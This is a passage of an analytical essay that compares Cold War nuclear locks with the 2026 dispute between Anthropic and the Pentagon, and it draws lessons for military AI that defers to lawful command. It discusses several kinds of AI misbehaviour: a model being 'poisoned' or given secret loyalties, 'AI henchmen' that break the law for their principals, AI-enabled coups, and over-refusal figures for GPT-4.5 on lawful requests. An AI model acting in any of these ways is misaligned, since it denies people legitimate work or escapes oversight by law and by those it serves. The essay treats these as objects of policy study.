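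Amodei's argument about surveillance was only partly about reliability. He feared that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but he also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". An "all lawful uses" clause offers little protection if the law is out of date. That is a serious reason to change the law, but the Pentagon's objection is also strongest here, because Anthropic was asking the government to accept a private company's view of what Congress ought to have prohibited.

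Anthropic answered the charge that it was holding the military hostage by saying that the military could leave. Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Pentagon to another supplier. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that the company's lawyer told the appeals court the government could simply stop buying Claude if it distrusted the model. The government's lawyer replied that the department had needed to act quickly.

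Anthropic also denied that it could interfere with an operation. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the company said it had no "kill switch" and could not see what happened to Claude after delivery. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a new version to alter its behavior, and the Pentagon and its contractors test that version before they install it.

### Two laws and two courts

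Hegseth had used two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his actions under each in a different court. It filed both cases on 9 March. In one, Lin temporarily blocked the government's actions on 26 March. In the other, a panel of the appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the panel as weighing financial harm to "a single private company" against judges managing the supply of military AI "during an active military conflict". The final rulings split the same way, with Lin's court siding with Anthropic and the appeals court with the government.

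| | District court, California | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, Judge Lin | 25 September 2026, 2 to 1 |
| Law | Section 3252, on defense procurement | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose acts create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, malicious functions, or other ways to "subvert" a system | Sabotage, malicious functions, taking data, or other ways to "manipulate" a product |
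| Does the law reach Anthropic? | No | Yes |
| Did the government punish speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair hearing? | No | Yes, after the exclusion |

Much of the disagreement over the statutes is about their wording. Lin read Section 3252 as a law against covert acts such as hacking and hidden code, and she held that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. The government's account of the danger changed during the case. In mid-March, Michael warned that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and by the summer the government's lawyers were arguing that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. They conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, which left only the claim that Anthropic in particular could not be trusted.

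Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), which went the other way. The 2018 act lets the department exclude a product if anyone might "manipulate" how it is built or run and so stop it from working. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the military operation had then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. The majority found this sufficient. Bot Mutiny reports that it had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends on what a company does, not on why.

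The majority reasoned similarly about the lack of a kill switch. Anthropic could not access the version the Pentagon already had, but it would shape the next one, and the department could not use AI that stayed "trapped in amber". The majority also accepted that Hegseth could make "a clean break" instead of examining every contractor's use of Claude.

The point about new versions is sound even though Anthropic cannot switch off an old one, but it applies to every AI developer. A rival that had signed the "any lawful use" clause could still deliver an update that refused certain orders. The Pentagon could reply that Anthropic has more reason than its rivals to train a model against two uses because it has publicly called them unacceptable. That is plausible, but a company planning secret sabotage would be unlikely to announce its objections and offer to help install a competitor's product.

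The evidence of past refusals is also weaker than the majority suggested. In California, the government's lawyers repeatedly cited a 2025 example in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of its prompts. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result.

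Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" should be read in light of the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires intentionally subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

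Her warning applies beyond AI companies. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by the technology trade association CCIA, objects that the ruling leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk. Almost every software supplier limits how customers may use its product, and the majority's definition gives no obvious way to tell which limits count as a risk, so in practice the secretary decides.

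On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of former security officials supported the request. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed panels that sided with the executive. Meanwhile the designation under the 2018 act stands.

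### Was the designation retaliation?

The two courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking publicly, in violation of the First Amendment, while the majority in Washington found that it had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term.

The timing alone does not show whether the government was responding to Amodei's public statement or to Anthropic's refusal. The measures came a day after the statement, but the statement was also the refusal, and the measures came on the date Hegseth had set for an answer. The government argued that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without a public statement.

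Michael's four-page memorandum justifying the designation is better evidence. He wrote that the risk grew as Anthropic used the negotiations for its own public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A company's press interviews have little bearing on whether its software is safe. Michael also wrote the memorandum after Hegseth had announced the designation, and two days before telling Anthropic that a deal was close. The government also kept working with the company. Lin cites April news reports that the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun using Anthropic's newer model, Mythos.

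The government's arguments make the majority's explanation harder to accept. In California its lawyers said they feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever rights the contract gave the department. Lin took this as a concession that signing the clause would not have prevented the company's exclusion. If so, the refusal to sign cannot be the whole reason for it. Hegseth clearly wanted the clause for its own sake, and he could lawfully have stopped buying Claude when he did not get it, as Lin's ruling still allows him to do. Her finding of retaliation is most convincing for the measures that went beyond ending purchases, such as the government-wide ban and the order to private companies.

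### What other suppliers accepted and what the rules require

Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and "would never hold any veto power" over it. Since his January order covers every AI contract, those vendors presumably accepted "any lawful use" as the basic term. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", so OpenAI may have kept some technical restraint. Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a leaked message to his staff, but he was not neutral, since he was a competitor who had just lost the Pentagon's business.

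Companies' terms do not always reflect their employees' views. Some OpenAI and Google employees, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. A group of former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed one. The Pentagon's civilian leaders were the ones who refused Anthropic's limits, so the refusal is weak evidence of what serving officers wanted.

Under an "any lawful use" clause, the remaining limits are the law and the government's own policies, neither of which forbids autonomous weapons. The January 2023 version of Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires such weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive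 them, though the deputy secretary can waive those reviews when there is an urgent military need. Because the directive is department policy, the department's leaders can change it without asking Congress.

The commitments on nuclear weapons are stricter. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, a policy statement, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defense authorization act of December 2024, Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out such a decision requires positive human action. But a posture review does not bind later presidents, and the act states a policy without setting a penalty for violating it. These texts all predate Hegseth's strategy of January 2026, so current practice may differ.

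### Who could lift the limit

The military also depended on outside suppliers for its nuclear locks. The Atomic Energy Commission's laboratories built them, but the codes stayed within the chain of command. Sandia's engineers had no codes to withhold, and the laboratory had no contract excluding targets it objected to, so a president could have a weapon unlocked without its agreement.

Unlike a PAL, Anthropic's limits could not be unlocked by a code from a president or a general. Under the contract, only Anthropic could make an exception, so the limits applied even to the president. That is an advantage for people who worry about unlawful or abusive orders from the top, because a PAL offers no protection against them. It is also why Hegseth could call the contract term a veto, even though, as far as the court record shows, it never stopped a military operation.

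Giving commanders control over every permission would address the complaint about a veto but would not remove the supplier's influence over how the system behaves. A technician could check an early four-digit lock by trying all 10,000 combinations and confirming that only one opened it, but nobody can test a language model on every possible prompt. If a model misbehaves on one prompt in 100,000, a random test of 10,000 prompts has about a 90 percent chance of missing the fault. The Pentagon would still have to trust whoever trained the model, even a supplier that had agreed to all its terms.

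## Why some forces accepted locks and others did not

Four of the six forces compared here eventually came under coded controls. Allied and American units in NATO received locks after Kennedy's 1962 order, Minuteman crews no longer held their enable code from 1977, and by 1997 American submarine crews needed a message from outside to get at their launch keys. Britain never put such a control on its own weapons, and the Pentagon cut off a supplier rather than accept two limits on its use of AI.

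| Force | Who wanted the control | Stated objection | Who held the code or the power to restrict | Who paid | What finally moved the force | Years from first proposal to a binding control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allied forces in NATO | RAND, weapons scientists, the Joint Committee, Kennedy's advisers | Little on record from allies; the Joint Chiefs called the weapons "adequately safe" | American commanders, at a level still secret | Atomic Energy Commission | Presidential order and a halt to new weapons | At least 8 (1958 to 1966 or later) |
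| American forces in NATO | Kennedy's advisers | Lost communications could disarm the troops | American commanders, at a level still secret | Atomic Energy Commission | Presidential order | 8 to 18 (1958 to between 1966 and 1976) |
| Minuteman crews | McNamara's office, Fletcher's study group, later Blair | Delay, and interference with a wartime order | Military headquarters | Air Force | A wish to use fewer crews | 16 (1961 to 1977) |
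| US missile submarines | Outside critics, then the 1992 committee | Communications, reliability, trust in officers | Military headquarters | Not public | The committee's advice, which became Pentagon policy | About 20 (late 1970s to 1997) |
| British submarines and bombers | Zuckerman | An insult to officers; later, the need for a last resort | Nobody, as there was no code | Nobody | Nothing | No control after 60 (1966 to 2026) |
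| Pentagon users of Claude | Anthropic | A company should not veto lawful operations | Anthropic, by contract | No separate cost | Nothing | No technical control; contract limits lasted about two years |

The last column depends on what counts as a first proposal. Holland dated the campaign for submarine locks to the late 1970s. But according to the State Department record of Acheson's briefing, Stern was already talking in February 1961 about "raising the threshold of command" for the Navy's Atlantic forces, which included the first missile submarines. It is unclear whether Stern meant a code. If he did, the submarines went without one for 36 years after the first proposal.

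The Navy finished the new controls three years after the Pentagon adopted them as policy, so most of its delay came before anyone in authority had made a decision. The locks in Europe took longer, but the revised schedule still had them finished within four years of Kennedy's order. Some tactical weapons, perhaps outside NATO, went without locks for another decade. The main question is therefore why decisions to require a code came so late or never came.

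### Orders, Congress and outside reviewers

President Kennedy's direct order best explains why the weapons held by American forces in NATO were locked. The Joint Chiefs and the Joint Committee had doubts about locking them, and without the order the weapons would probably have stayed unlocked. But no president had to order the change to the Minuteman in 1977, and the submarine controls followed a Pentagon review. In the dispute with Anthropic, the president used his authority to oppose the limits.

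*Nuclear Command and Civilian Control*, an essay from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the concessions presidents might make to military expertise leave civilian control of nuclear weapons precarious. Kennedy made such a concession when he ordered the locks but left open the most important question, who would hold the codes.

Congress mattered most at the beginning. Feaver told the Senate in 2017 that "far-seeing congressional advocates" had pressed for PALs, which is true of the weapons assigned to allies. The Joint Committee had leverage over those weapons because the law required certain agreements with allies to be before Congress for a set period. In September 1962 Holifield told Lemnitzer that most members of Congress wrongly believed the military was following the law on custody, and that the committee had to keep faith with them. This was close to a threat, although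 Holifield also stressed that the committee had worked in secret and published nothing.

The same hearing is the best evidence that Congress had limited influence. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy had written to Kennedy about its doubts, but American units got their locks anyway. In the 1970s Blair worked through members of Congress to change the Minuteman, but the command's own history gives a different reason for the change. Congress had no visible part in the decision on submarines.

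Outside review explains the submarine case very well and the other cases less well. The Air Force built the enable switch that Fletcher's group recommended for the Minuteman, but until 1977 crews could operate it without a code from outside. In Britain, Zuckerman's advice failed. The 1992 committee had a stronger position because a secretary of defense had asked for its advice on coded controls at sea, and the Pentagon then made that advice binding. Reviewers could recommend a code, but someone with authority over the force had to insist that it be secret.

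### Money and bargains

The services did not have to give up other weapons to pay for the NATO locks, because the money came through the Atomic Energy Commission. According to the White House memorandum, the commission already had funds for research on better locks. This probably made the program easier to start, but it did not remove the Chiefs' objections, which Lemnitzer was still voicing after the commission had asked for the money.

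Outside funding explains little in the other cases. Strategic Air Command changed the Minuteman panels as part of an Air Force program. Britain did not fit locks to its bombs, although they would have been fairly cheap. The Pentagon rejected Anthropic's limits, although they already existed and cost it nothing extra.

A better predictor of acceptance is whether the force got something it wanted. If Kennedy halted new weapons for allies, as the National Security Archive says, allied units could expect more weapons once the locks were coming. Strategic Air Command needed fewer Minuteman crews once it had a working code, and positive control had let it launch its bombers on warning. Nobody offered the American or British submarine services anything comparable. The Royal Navy never accepted a lock, and the US Navy accepted one only after the Pentagon required it.

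This explanation has two clear exceptions. Kennedy's halt covered only weapons for allied forces, so it cannot explain why American units accepted locks. The US Navy also got nothing obvious in return for its new controls in the 1990s.

The idea that services accepted locks as part of a bargain is too easy to confirm in hindsight, because a large service always wants something and a historian who looks for a bargain around the time it accepted locks will usually find one. The evidence for a Minuteman bargain is strong because the command's history and two Air Force captains connected the new procedures to the change in crew duty. For NATO, the bargain is largely an inference from the timing and from one unnamed commander in Garwin's memoir.

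Anthropic also had something the Pentagon wanted, its model Claude. But a bargain over controls depends on the force having no other supplier, and the Pentagon could buy other models. An allied air force in 1962 could hardly get hydrogen bombs from anyone but the United States. Lemnitzer told the Joint Committee that the United States still had "a complete veto" over allies' purchases of American nuclear-capable missiles. He expected this control to weaken if allies could one day turn to Britain or France for help with nuclear weapons of their own.

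### Design and the fear of surprise attack

In all four cases of acceptance, the code stayed inside the military chain of command, whereas only Anthropic could lift its limits. This suggests that armed forces will accept a control more readily if their own commanders can release it. But Anthropic's is the only case of a supplier-held limit, and the president also opposed it, so it is hard to separate the effect of the president's opposition from the effect of the company's control.

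Protecting the weapon's reliability seems to have mattered less. The submarine control was a safe that left the missile untouched, and the Minuteman panel did not alter the warhead. But many of the NATO locks were switches inside the weapons, and the services still had to accept them. A good design was also not enough by itself, since Britain could have used a safe like the American one but has shown no public sign of wanting to.

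Reduced fear of surprise attack is the weakest explanation for why forces accepted locks. It fits the American submarines, which got new controls after the Cold War. But Kennedy ordered the NATO locks between the Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis, when fear of war was very high. Strategic Air Command gave up its launch crews' independence in 1977, while it was still preparing for a Soviet first strike. British submarines have normally been at several days' notice to fire since the 1990s, yet they still carry everything they need to launch.

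A combination of causes explains the cases better than any single one. A force accepted a lock when it benefited from it or when someone with authority required it, and in either case its own commanders kept the code. This doesn't explain why a force that had been overruled would carry out the decision properly, a question Feaver's work addresses.

### Feaver's theory of civilian control

Feaver was arguing against an older theory by the political scientist Samuel Huntington. *The Soldier and the State* (1957) proposed a bargain in which civilians leave military affairs to a professional officer corps, and the officers in return obey any legitimate government. This bargain was hard to apply to locks because the Chiefs and Kennedy's advisers disagreed about what counted as a military affair.

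*Guarding the guardians* (Feaver, 1992) traces American policy on the custody of nuclear weapons from 1945 onward and contrasts two styles of control. Under delegative control, civilians set the policy and trust officers to carry it out, while under assertive control they restrict what officers are able to do, even if this causes friction. In the always/never problem, the demand that weapons always work favors delegation, and the demand that nobody misuse them favors restriction.

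This describes American policy well. Eisenhower's advance authority was delegative, and Kennedy's locks were assertive. Wiesner's later assurance that commanders could hold the codes again left room for delegation. But the dilemma applied to every service, so it does not explain why the Air Force accepted a binding code on its missiles twenty years before the Navy did.

Feaver's later theory is more useful for that question. *Armed servants* (Feaver, 2003) treats civilians as principals who give instructions and the military as an agent that carries them out. The agent "works" if it does what the civilians want and "shirks" if it pursues its own preferences. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) explains that shirking includes foot-dragging and damaging leaks as well as open disobedience. Whether officers shirk depends on how far their preferences differ from the civilians', how likely the civilians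 are to notice, and whether the civilians would punish it.

A simple version of the calculation is that an officer shirks when

b > p × c

where b is the benefit of shirking, p is the chance of being caught and punished, and c is the cost of the punishment. Suppose a command values unlocked missiles at 10 points and a punishment would cost it 50. It gains by shirking if the chance of punishment is below 20 percent. Civilians can change the decision by inspecting more often or punishing more severely. They can also lower b by making the lock less of a burden, or by giving the command something in return for real compliance.

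The code of eight zeros was shirking only if someone had told the command to use secret codes, and no such order has come to light. It closely resembles shirking because McNamara's staff could easily confirm that the launch centers had enable panels, but would have had to look harder to find out whether the code was secret. If Blair is right about the command's motive, it installed the panels but deliberately defeated their purpose by using a code that was not secret.

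Civilians also cannot rely on the threat of a court-martial to prevent an unauthorized nuclear launch, because it means little to a commander who believes that the war has already started. A lock makes such a launch impossible without the code. But military personnel still have to set and guard the code, so the opportunity to shirk moves from firing the weapon to managing it.

### Does the theory do better than self-interest?

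Self-interest explains much of why some forces accepted locks and others did not. A self-interested service would resist a control that threatens its budget or freedom and accept one that helps it. Miller more or less said this about the Navy in the Naval Submarine League's *Discussions*. Self-interest also fits Strategic Air Command's conversion in 1977, the allies' tolerance of locks, the Royal Navy's refusal and the Pentagon's reaction to Anthropic.

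It is worse at explaining the American units in Europe and the US submarine force, both of which accepted controls that their leaders had argued against. Agency theory can explain these cases because it includes orders and the fear of punishment. Two months after Kennedy's order, the Chiefs sent McNamara an installation schedule, and the Navy fitted its safes on time. Agency theory has much less to explain in Britain, because no government is known to have ordered the Royal Navy to accept a lock.

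Feaver's account of how American civil-military relations changed over time poorly explains the military's response to the locks. In Owens's summary, the military mostly did what civilians wanted during the Cold War because civilians could monitor it fairly easily and officers expected punishment for shirking, especially after President Truman fired General Douglas MacArthur. It shirked more in the 1990s, when officers thought President Bill Clinton unlikely to punish them. Compliance with the locks followed the opposite pattern. Strategic Air Command ran its launch centers with a known code during the Cold War, and the Navy complied promptly under Clinton.

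The theory can still account for this outcome. By 1994 the Navy had much less to lose from a lock, and an inspector can easily see whether a submarine has a new safe. These reasons are plausible, but they came after the outcome was known. The theory needs separate estimates of benefit, detection and punishment for each case, so it can fit almost any result unless someone measures them beforehand.

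Punishment is especially hard to measure here. Bessner and Lorber (2012), in *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, studied when civilians punish shirking. They chose two cases in which they had little doubt that insubordination had occurred: MacArthur's conduct in Korea and General Colin Powell's defeat of Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. The history of the locks includes no case that clear. No officer is publicly known to have lost a post over them, so officers had little evidence for judging the risk of punishment.

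Bargaining explains some of the differences between forces that punishment does not. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, argue that as technology lets civilians watch operations more closely, officers who see their autonomy disappearing will bargain more over the resources a president commits to a crisis. They studied military operations after the Cold War, but the locks involved a similar trade, in which NATO's commanders lost some freedom to use nuclear weapons and could expect to receive more of them.

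Feaver has since put more weight on norms. In *Right or Wrong*, Feaver (2025) concludes that he was "right enough in theory but perhaps not in practice," and stresses the democratic norm that civilians have the right to be wrong. That norm fits Holland's Navy quite well. With no known reward or threat, the service installed controls that some of its retired officers still considered unnecessary. Habitual obedience may explain this more simply than a calculation about getting caught.

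The services' cultures may also explain why some objections lasted so long. *Principled Agents* (2017), an article from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, extends Feaver's theory by arguing that each service interprets ambiguous policy through its own core beliefs. It also examines bargaining while officers are still advising on a policy, before they have to carry it out, which is when most of the resistance to locks occurred. The American and British navies both appealed to the honor and reliability of their officers when objecting to locks, which suggests that one country's budget process does not fully explain the resistance.

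*#Reviewing Four Guardians*, a Strategy Bridge review of Jeff Donnithorne's book on service culture, objects that officers who act on principle may be following the wrong principles for the problem they face. For example, trusting a captain's character is the wrong principle if the danger is a false message.

### Engineers and operators

Some disagreements came from what people knew about the weapons rather than what they wanted. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described a "certainty trough" in people's views of a technology. Those who build it are fairly uncertain about it because they know how it can fail. Committed users are the most confident. Outsiders and people committed to a rival technology are the most doubtful.

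In the United States, engineers at Sandia found that a fire or crash could send current through a weapon's circuits in ways its designers had not intended. Air Force leaders believed that the weapons were safe and tended to dismiss such warnings. The Air Force later stopped telling Sandia about some accidents, so neither group had both the full accident record and the engineers' knowledge of the circuits.

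Operators could be sincerely but wrongly confident in their procedures, because few units would ever experience a danger that people studying the whole stockpile could see. Suppose each weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. A unit that looks after 50 weapons for 20 years has about a 90 percent chance of never seeing one, so its officers would reasonably feel that their procedures worked. Yet with 7,000 weapons in Europe, the number Garwin used, the same risk would produce a serious accident about every 17 months on average.

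The engineers had blind spots too. They would not have to explain to soldiers under attack why a weapon would not unlock. Lemnitzer told Holifield's committee, in a friendly aside, that an agency can get "a lot of free advice from people who have no responsibility". The gap between the engineers and the forces narrowed when engineers went to see conditions in the field. Two Sandia technicians joined a military survey, and the Joint Staff briefing that Lemnitzer sent to Bundy cited the device Sandia then produced as an example of locks meeting more of the forces' needs. By then the Chiefs were preparing their own requirements for more advanced locks, which gave them a part in the design.

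This divide explains the arguments about safety better than those about authority. Kennedy and the Chiefs could not have settled who should hold the code by learning more about circuits. Some people also took the other side. Partridge, a retired Air Force general, recommended the lock, and Blair had been a launch officer before he campaigned for a working code.

### How much six cases can prove

There are seven explanations and only six cases. If a coin toss decided whether each explanation was present in each case, any one explanation would have a 7 in 64 chance of matching at least five of the six outcomes. The chance that at least one of the seven would do so is about 56 percent. Fitting all but one case is therefore weak evidence for an explanation by itself, and the argument has to rest mainly on documents that connect a cause to a decision.

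The cases are also not independent. Allied and American units in Europe got their locks under the same order, and British submarines carry American missiles. The choice of cases may also exaggerate resistance, because a control that a service accepted without complaint would have left fewer memoranda and letters.

The details that matter most for these comparisons, such as who held the codes in Europe, are secret. Secrecy also makes it hard to count how often forces quietly worked around the locks. Most people know about the code of eight zeros only because a former launch officer talked about it, and other locks that officially prevented unauthorized use may have been just as ineffective.

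Participants' recollections fill some of the gaps, but they are unreliable. In his letter to the Naval Submarine League, Holland dated the first locks in Europe to the 1950s, although Kennedy did not order them until 1962. He pictured a young Air Force captain beside the runway, holding up a blackboard with the code on it. He also wrote that the Air Force's locks had made two-man Minuteman crews depend on an outside input, which was not true until 1977. McNamara seems to have made a similar mistake.

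## What the history suggests for military AI that defers to lawful command

Armed forces are starting to give AI some of the work of staff officers and pilots. Much of the harm this AI could cause, for example by hacking a network or passing on a false order, would not involve a weapon with a lock. Some researchers therefore want AI to defer to lawful command, meaning that it acts on military orders only when they come from someone with legal authority to give them.

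*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) is the closest detailed proposal. It argues that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. It defines agents as systems that do computer work as competently as a human expert. It warns against the "AI henchman", which would obey a law only when breaking it would harm its employer more than it helped, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped. Supporters still describe the idea cautiously, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) calls it a "plausibly desirable" form of technology.

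Part of the motive is fear of what leaders could do if they no longer needed people to carry out their orders. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) warn that institutional leaders could have an AI workforce loyal only to them. Even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants today, as a summary of the report points out, and any of those people can refuse.

### How the system would handle an order

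A hypothetical AI system plans and flies missions for twenty unmanned aircraft. At 02:10 it receives an order, in the name of the regional commander, to destroy a coastal radar before 03:00.

The system first checks the sender's identity by verifying a digital signature made with the commander's key, much as a launch crew verifies authentication codes. A valid signature proves only that somebody used the key, who may not be the commander. After the attempt on President Ronald Reagan's life in 1981, hospital staff threw out his clothes along with the card that identified him to the military. The FBI found the card in a trash can, according to Knight-Boyle. For grave orders, the system could also require a second officer's signature.

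It then looks up the commander's authority in a register that higher headquarters keeps. The register shows who holds each post and what that person may order. Tonight the commander may order strikes on military targets inside a marked area, and anything outside it needs approval from Washington.

Finally, the system checks the limits that apply to everyone, such as the laws of war and the operation's rules of engagement. It estimates whether civilians are near the radar and compares that estimate with what the rules allow.

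| Order | Sender genuine? | Within the sender's authority? | Within legal limits? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the radar | Yes | Yes | Yes | Acts and records the order |
| The same, but a new image shows a bus beside the radar | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Sends the image to the commander and a military lawyer, and asks |
| Destroy a radar ten miles outside the area | Yes | No | Yes | Declines until Washington approves |
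| Destroy the first radar, signed by a commander who lost the post at midnight | Yes | No | Yes | Declines and informs the successor |
| Disable the car of an American politician | Yes | No | No | Declines, whoever sent it |

Unlike a PAL, which can only open or stay shut, this system can also ask questions about an order. This ability matters because almost all military orders are lawful, so even a small rate of mistaken refusals would affect many lawful orders. O'Keefe and colleagues cite results in which GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, refused 85 to 99 percent of the requests it should have refused and complied with 71 to 85 percent of those it should have accepted.

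Suppose a force issues 10,000 orders a year and ten are unlawful. At the better end of both ranges, the system would stop nearly all ten but would also decline about 1,500 lawful orders. The test did not involve military orders, and models have improved since. But even if the system wrongly declined only one lawful order in 1,000, about half its refusals would be mistakes. If the system asked an officer about doubtful orders, the officer could correct many of these errors, though asking would cause some delay.

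### Keep the code in the chain of command

Every force that accepted a binding lock had its own commanders holding the code, whereas the Pentagon cut off Anthropic because the company kept control of a limit itself. This suggests that the armed forces should keep the AI system's register and hold its keys, while the supplier should build the checks but have no say over particular orders.

A limit does not restrain anyone who can lift it. If the secretary of defense can rewrite the register without anyone else's approval, the system will stop a rogue colonel but may carry out any order the secretary signs. That was acceptable in a PAL, which existed to enforce decisions from the top, but it would defeat much of the purpose of law-following AI and comes close to the situation that Davidson and colleagues fear.

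One partial solution would be to separate two kinds of settings. Commanders would control those that change with the operation, such as areas, targets and hours. Changing a short list of permanent prohibitions, such as a ban on interfering in an American election, would require two signatures, one from an official who answers to Congress. Officers would keep all their lawful powers. The history is not encouraging, though, since the United States never gave host countries the separate code that Wohlstetter had suggested.

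The keys would also not protect against what Davidson and colleagues call secret loyalties, which someone could train into a model and others would find hard to detect. The person to whom the model was secretly loyal would be like a code holder nobody else knew about.

### Pay from outside the service's budget

The Atomic Energy Commission paid for the NATO locks, and Congress could pay for checks on military AI from a separate account. This lesson is the weakest, because outside money did not end the Joint Chiefs' objections.

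Outside funding would probably do even less to reduce military resistance to controls on AI than it did for permissive action links. Much of the burden on a service would be lost time and capability, which no budget can restore. A commander whose aircraft have circled for four minutes waiting for a lawyer will mind the delay just as much if another agency bought the software. O'Keefe and colleagues call every built-in legal constraint "a tax on the principal's goals", and they expect that some buyers would choose AI henchmen, which would break the law for their principals, if the market offered them.

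Outside money would be more useful for testing. Mechanical locks stayed in use until about 1987, but suppliers replace AI models within months, and each new model needs testing again. A military service that paid for the tests itself would be tempted to skip some. A separate account would also mean that the testers didn't have to work for the command waiting for the model.

### Tie the control to something the force wants

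Strategic Air Command accepted a working code on the Minuteman when the code let it manage with fewer crews. AI offers a similar but larger bargain, because a force that could show its AI reliably rejected false orders might be allowed to let it do more without a person approving each step. Officers also have their own reason to want the AI to check who is giving an order and whether that person has the authority, since an enemy who could forge orders could turn the force's aircraft against it.

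Stopping outsiders is only part of the control's purpose. In 1962 Lemnitzer and Holifield wanted locks that would stop foreigners but had doubts about locks that would stop Americans. Armed forces today will probably welcome checks that stop hackers and be much less receptive to a check that might stop a general. If engineers start with the checks against hackers, they may never add the one that could stop a general.

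The bargain could also reduce safety overall. It was a good trade for Minuteman because the code restrained both officers, even though it allowed one to sleep. Removing people is riskier when the danger is an unlawful order from above. If such an order had to pass through ten officers, each with an independent 20 percent chance of refusing, it would get through about 11 percent of the time. Suppose ten copies of one AI model replaced them, and the model refused such orders 85 percent of the time. If all the copies responded alike, the order would get through 15 percent of the time, even though each copy would be far more likely to refuse than each officer was.

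O'Keefe and colleagues consider a "diverse and imperfectly loyal human workforce" an important safeguard against tyranny. Real officers influence one another, so they would be a weaker safeguard than the officers in this example. But a military that replaces them with AI still has to count the loss of that safeguard along with the savings.

### Plan for broken communications

Wiesner answered the worry about lost codes by arguing that a unit able to receive an order could receive a code with it. A digital signature can also arrive with the order, but a system that asks questions has to transmit as well as receive, and then wait for a reply. An enemy will try to jam that link when it matters most, so somebody has to decide beforehand what the system does if it receives nothing. Nuclear forces tried several solutions to this problem.

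| Response to silence | Nuclear example | Use for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turn back | Bombers under positive control | Attacks that can wait, like the one on the radar |
| Become ready to fire | The 1961 Minuteman design, if a missile lost its link to the launch center | Hard to justify, since an enemy could remove the control by cutting the link |
| Follow earlier instructions | Eisenhower's advance authority; Britain's letters of last resort | Defending a ship or base from incoming missiles |

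Eisenhower's instructions set conditions and lapsed once a commander could reach the president, so they are a better model for the last row of the table than the British letters. An AI system guarding a ship might be authorized to shoot down missiles within twenty miles for the next six hours, and need a new order to do anything else.

An enemy who learned these rules could exploit them. If attacks stop whenever the link fails, jamming becomes an easy defense. Commanders would then have good reason to ask for wider advance authority, and granting enough of it would remove most of the control. Even so, this lesson applies to military AI better than the others do, because unreliable communications pose much the same problem for an unmanned aircraft as for a submarine.

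### Check that the control binds in daily practice

The Minuteman panel looked like a lock, but every crew knew its code, so it did not lock them out. Controls on military AI could easily become just as ineffective. A headquarters might register every officer as authorized to give every order. A watch team might share one key, or a unit might keep using a version without the checks after the exercise it was issued for.

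A supplier's published rules would not reveal any of this. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* warns that Claude's behavior might not always match the document, and that some models for specialized uses do not fully fit it. A military version could be one of those, so inspectors need to test the system the unit uses.

O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, want governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told to break it, before giving them government power. The code of eight zeros is a reason to keep checking afterward. Inspectors could send unannounced orders with a deliberate fault, such as an expired authority. They would need to visit many units, because if one unit in fifty had disabled its checks, visits to thirty units at random would miss the problem about 55 percent of the time. With 150 visits, that chance would fall to about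 5 percent.

Officers could fairly object that sending false orders through a live system is dangerous, because people may start to mistake a strange but genuine order for another test. Inspections can also lead units to hide their evasion, as Feaver's "paradox of control" would predict. Inspectors should therefore also count how often the system refuses lawful orders, because units that face many mistaken refusals have the most reason to bypass it.

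### A number and a judgment

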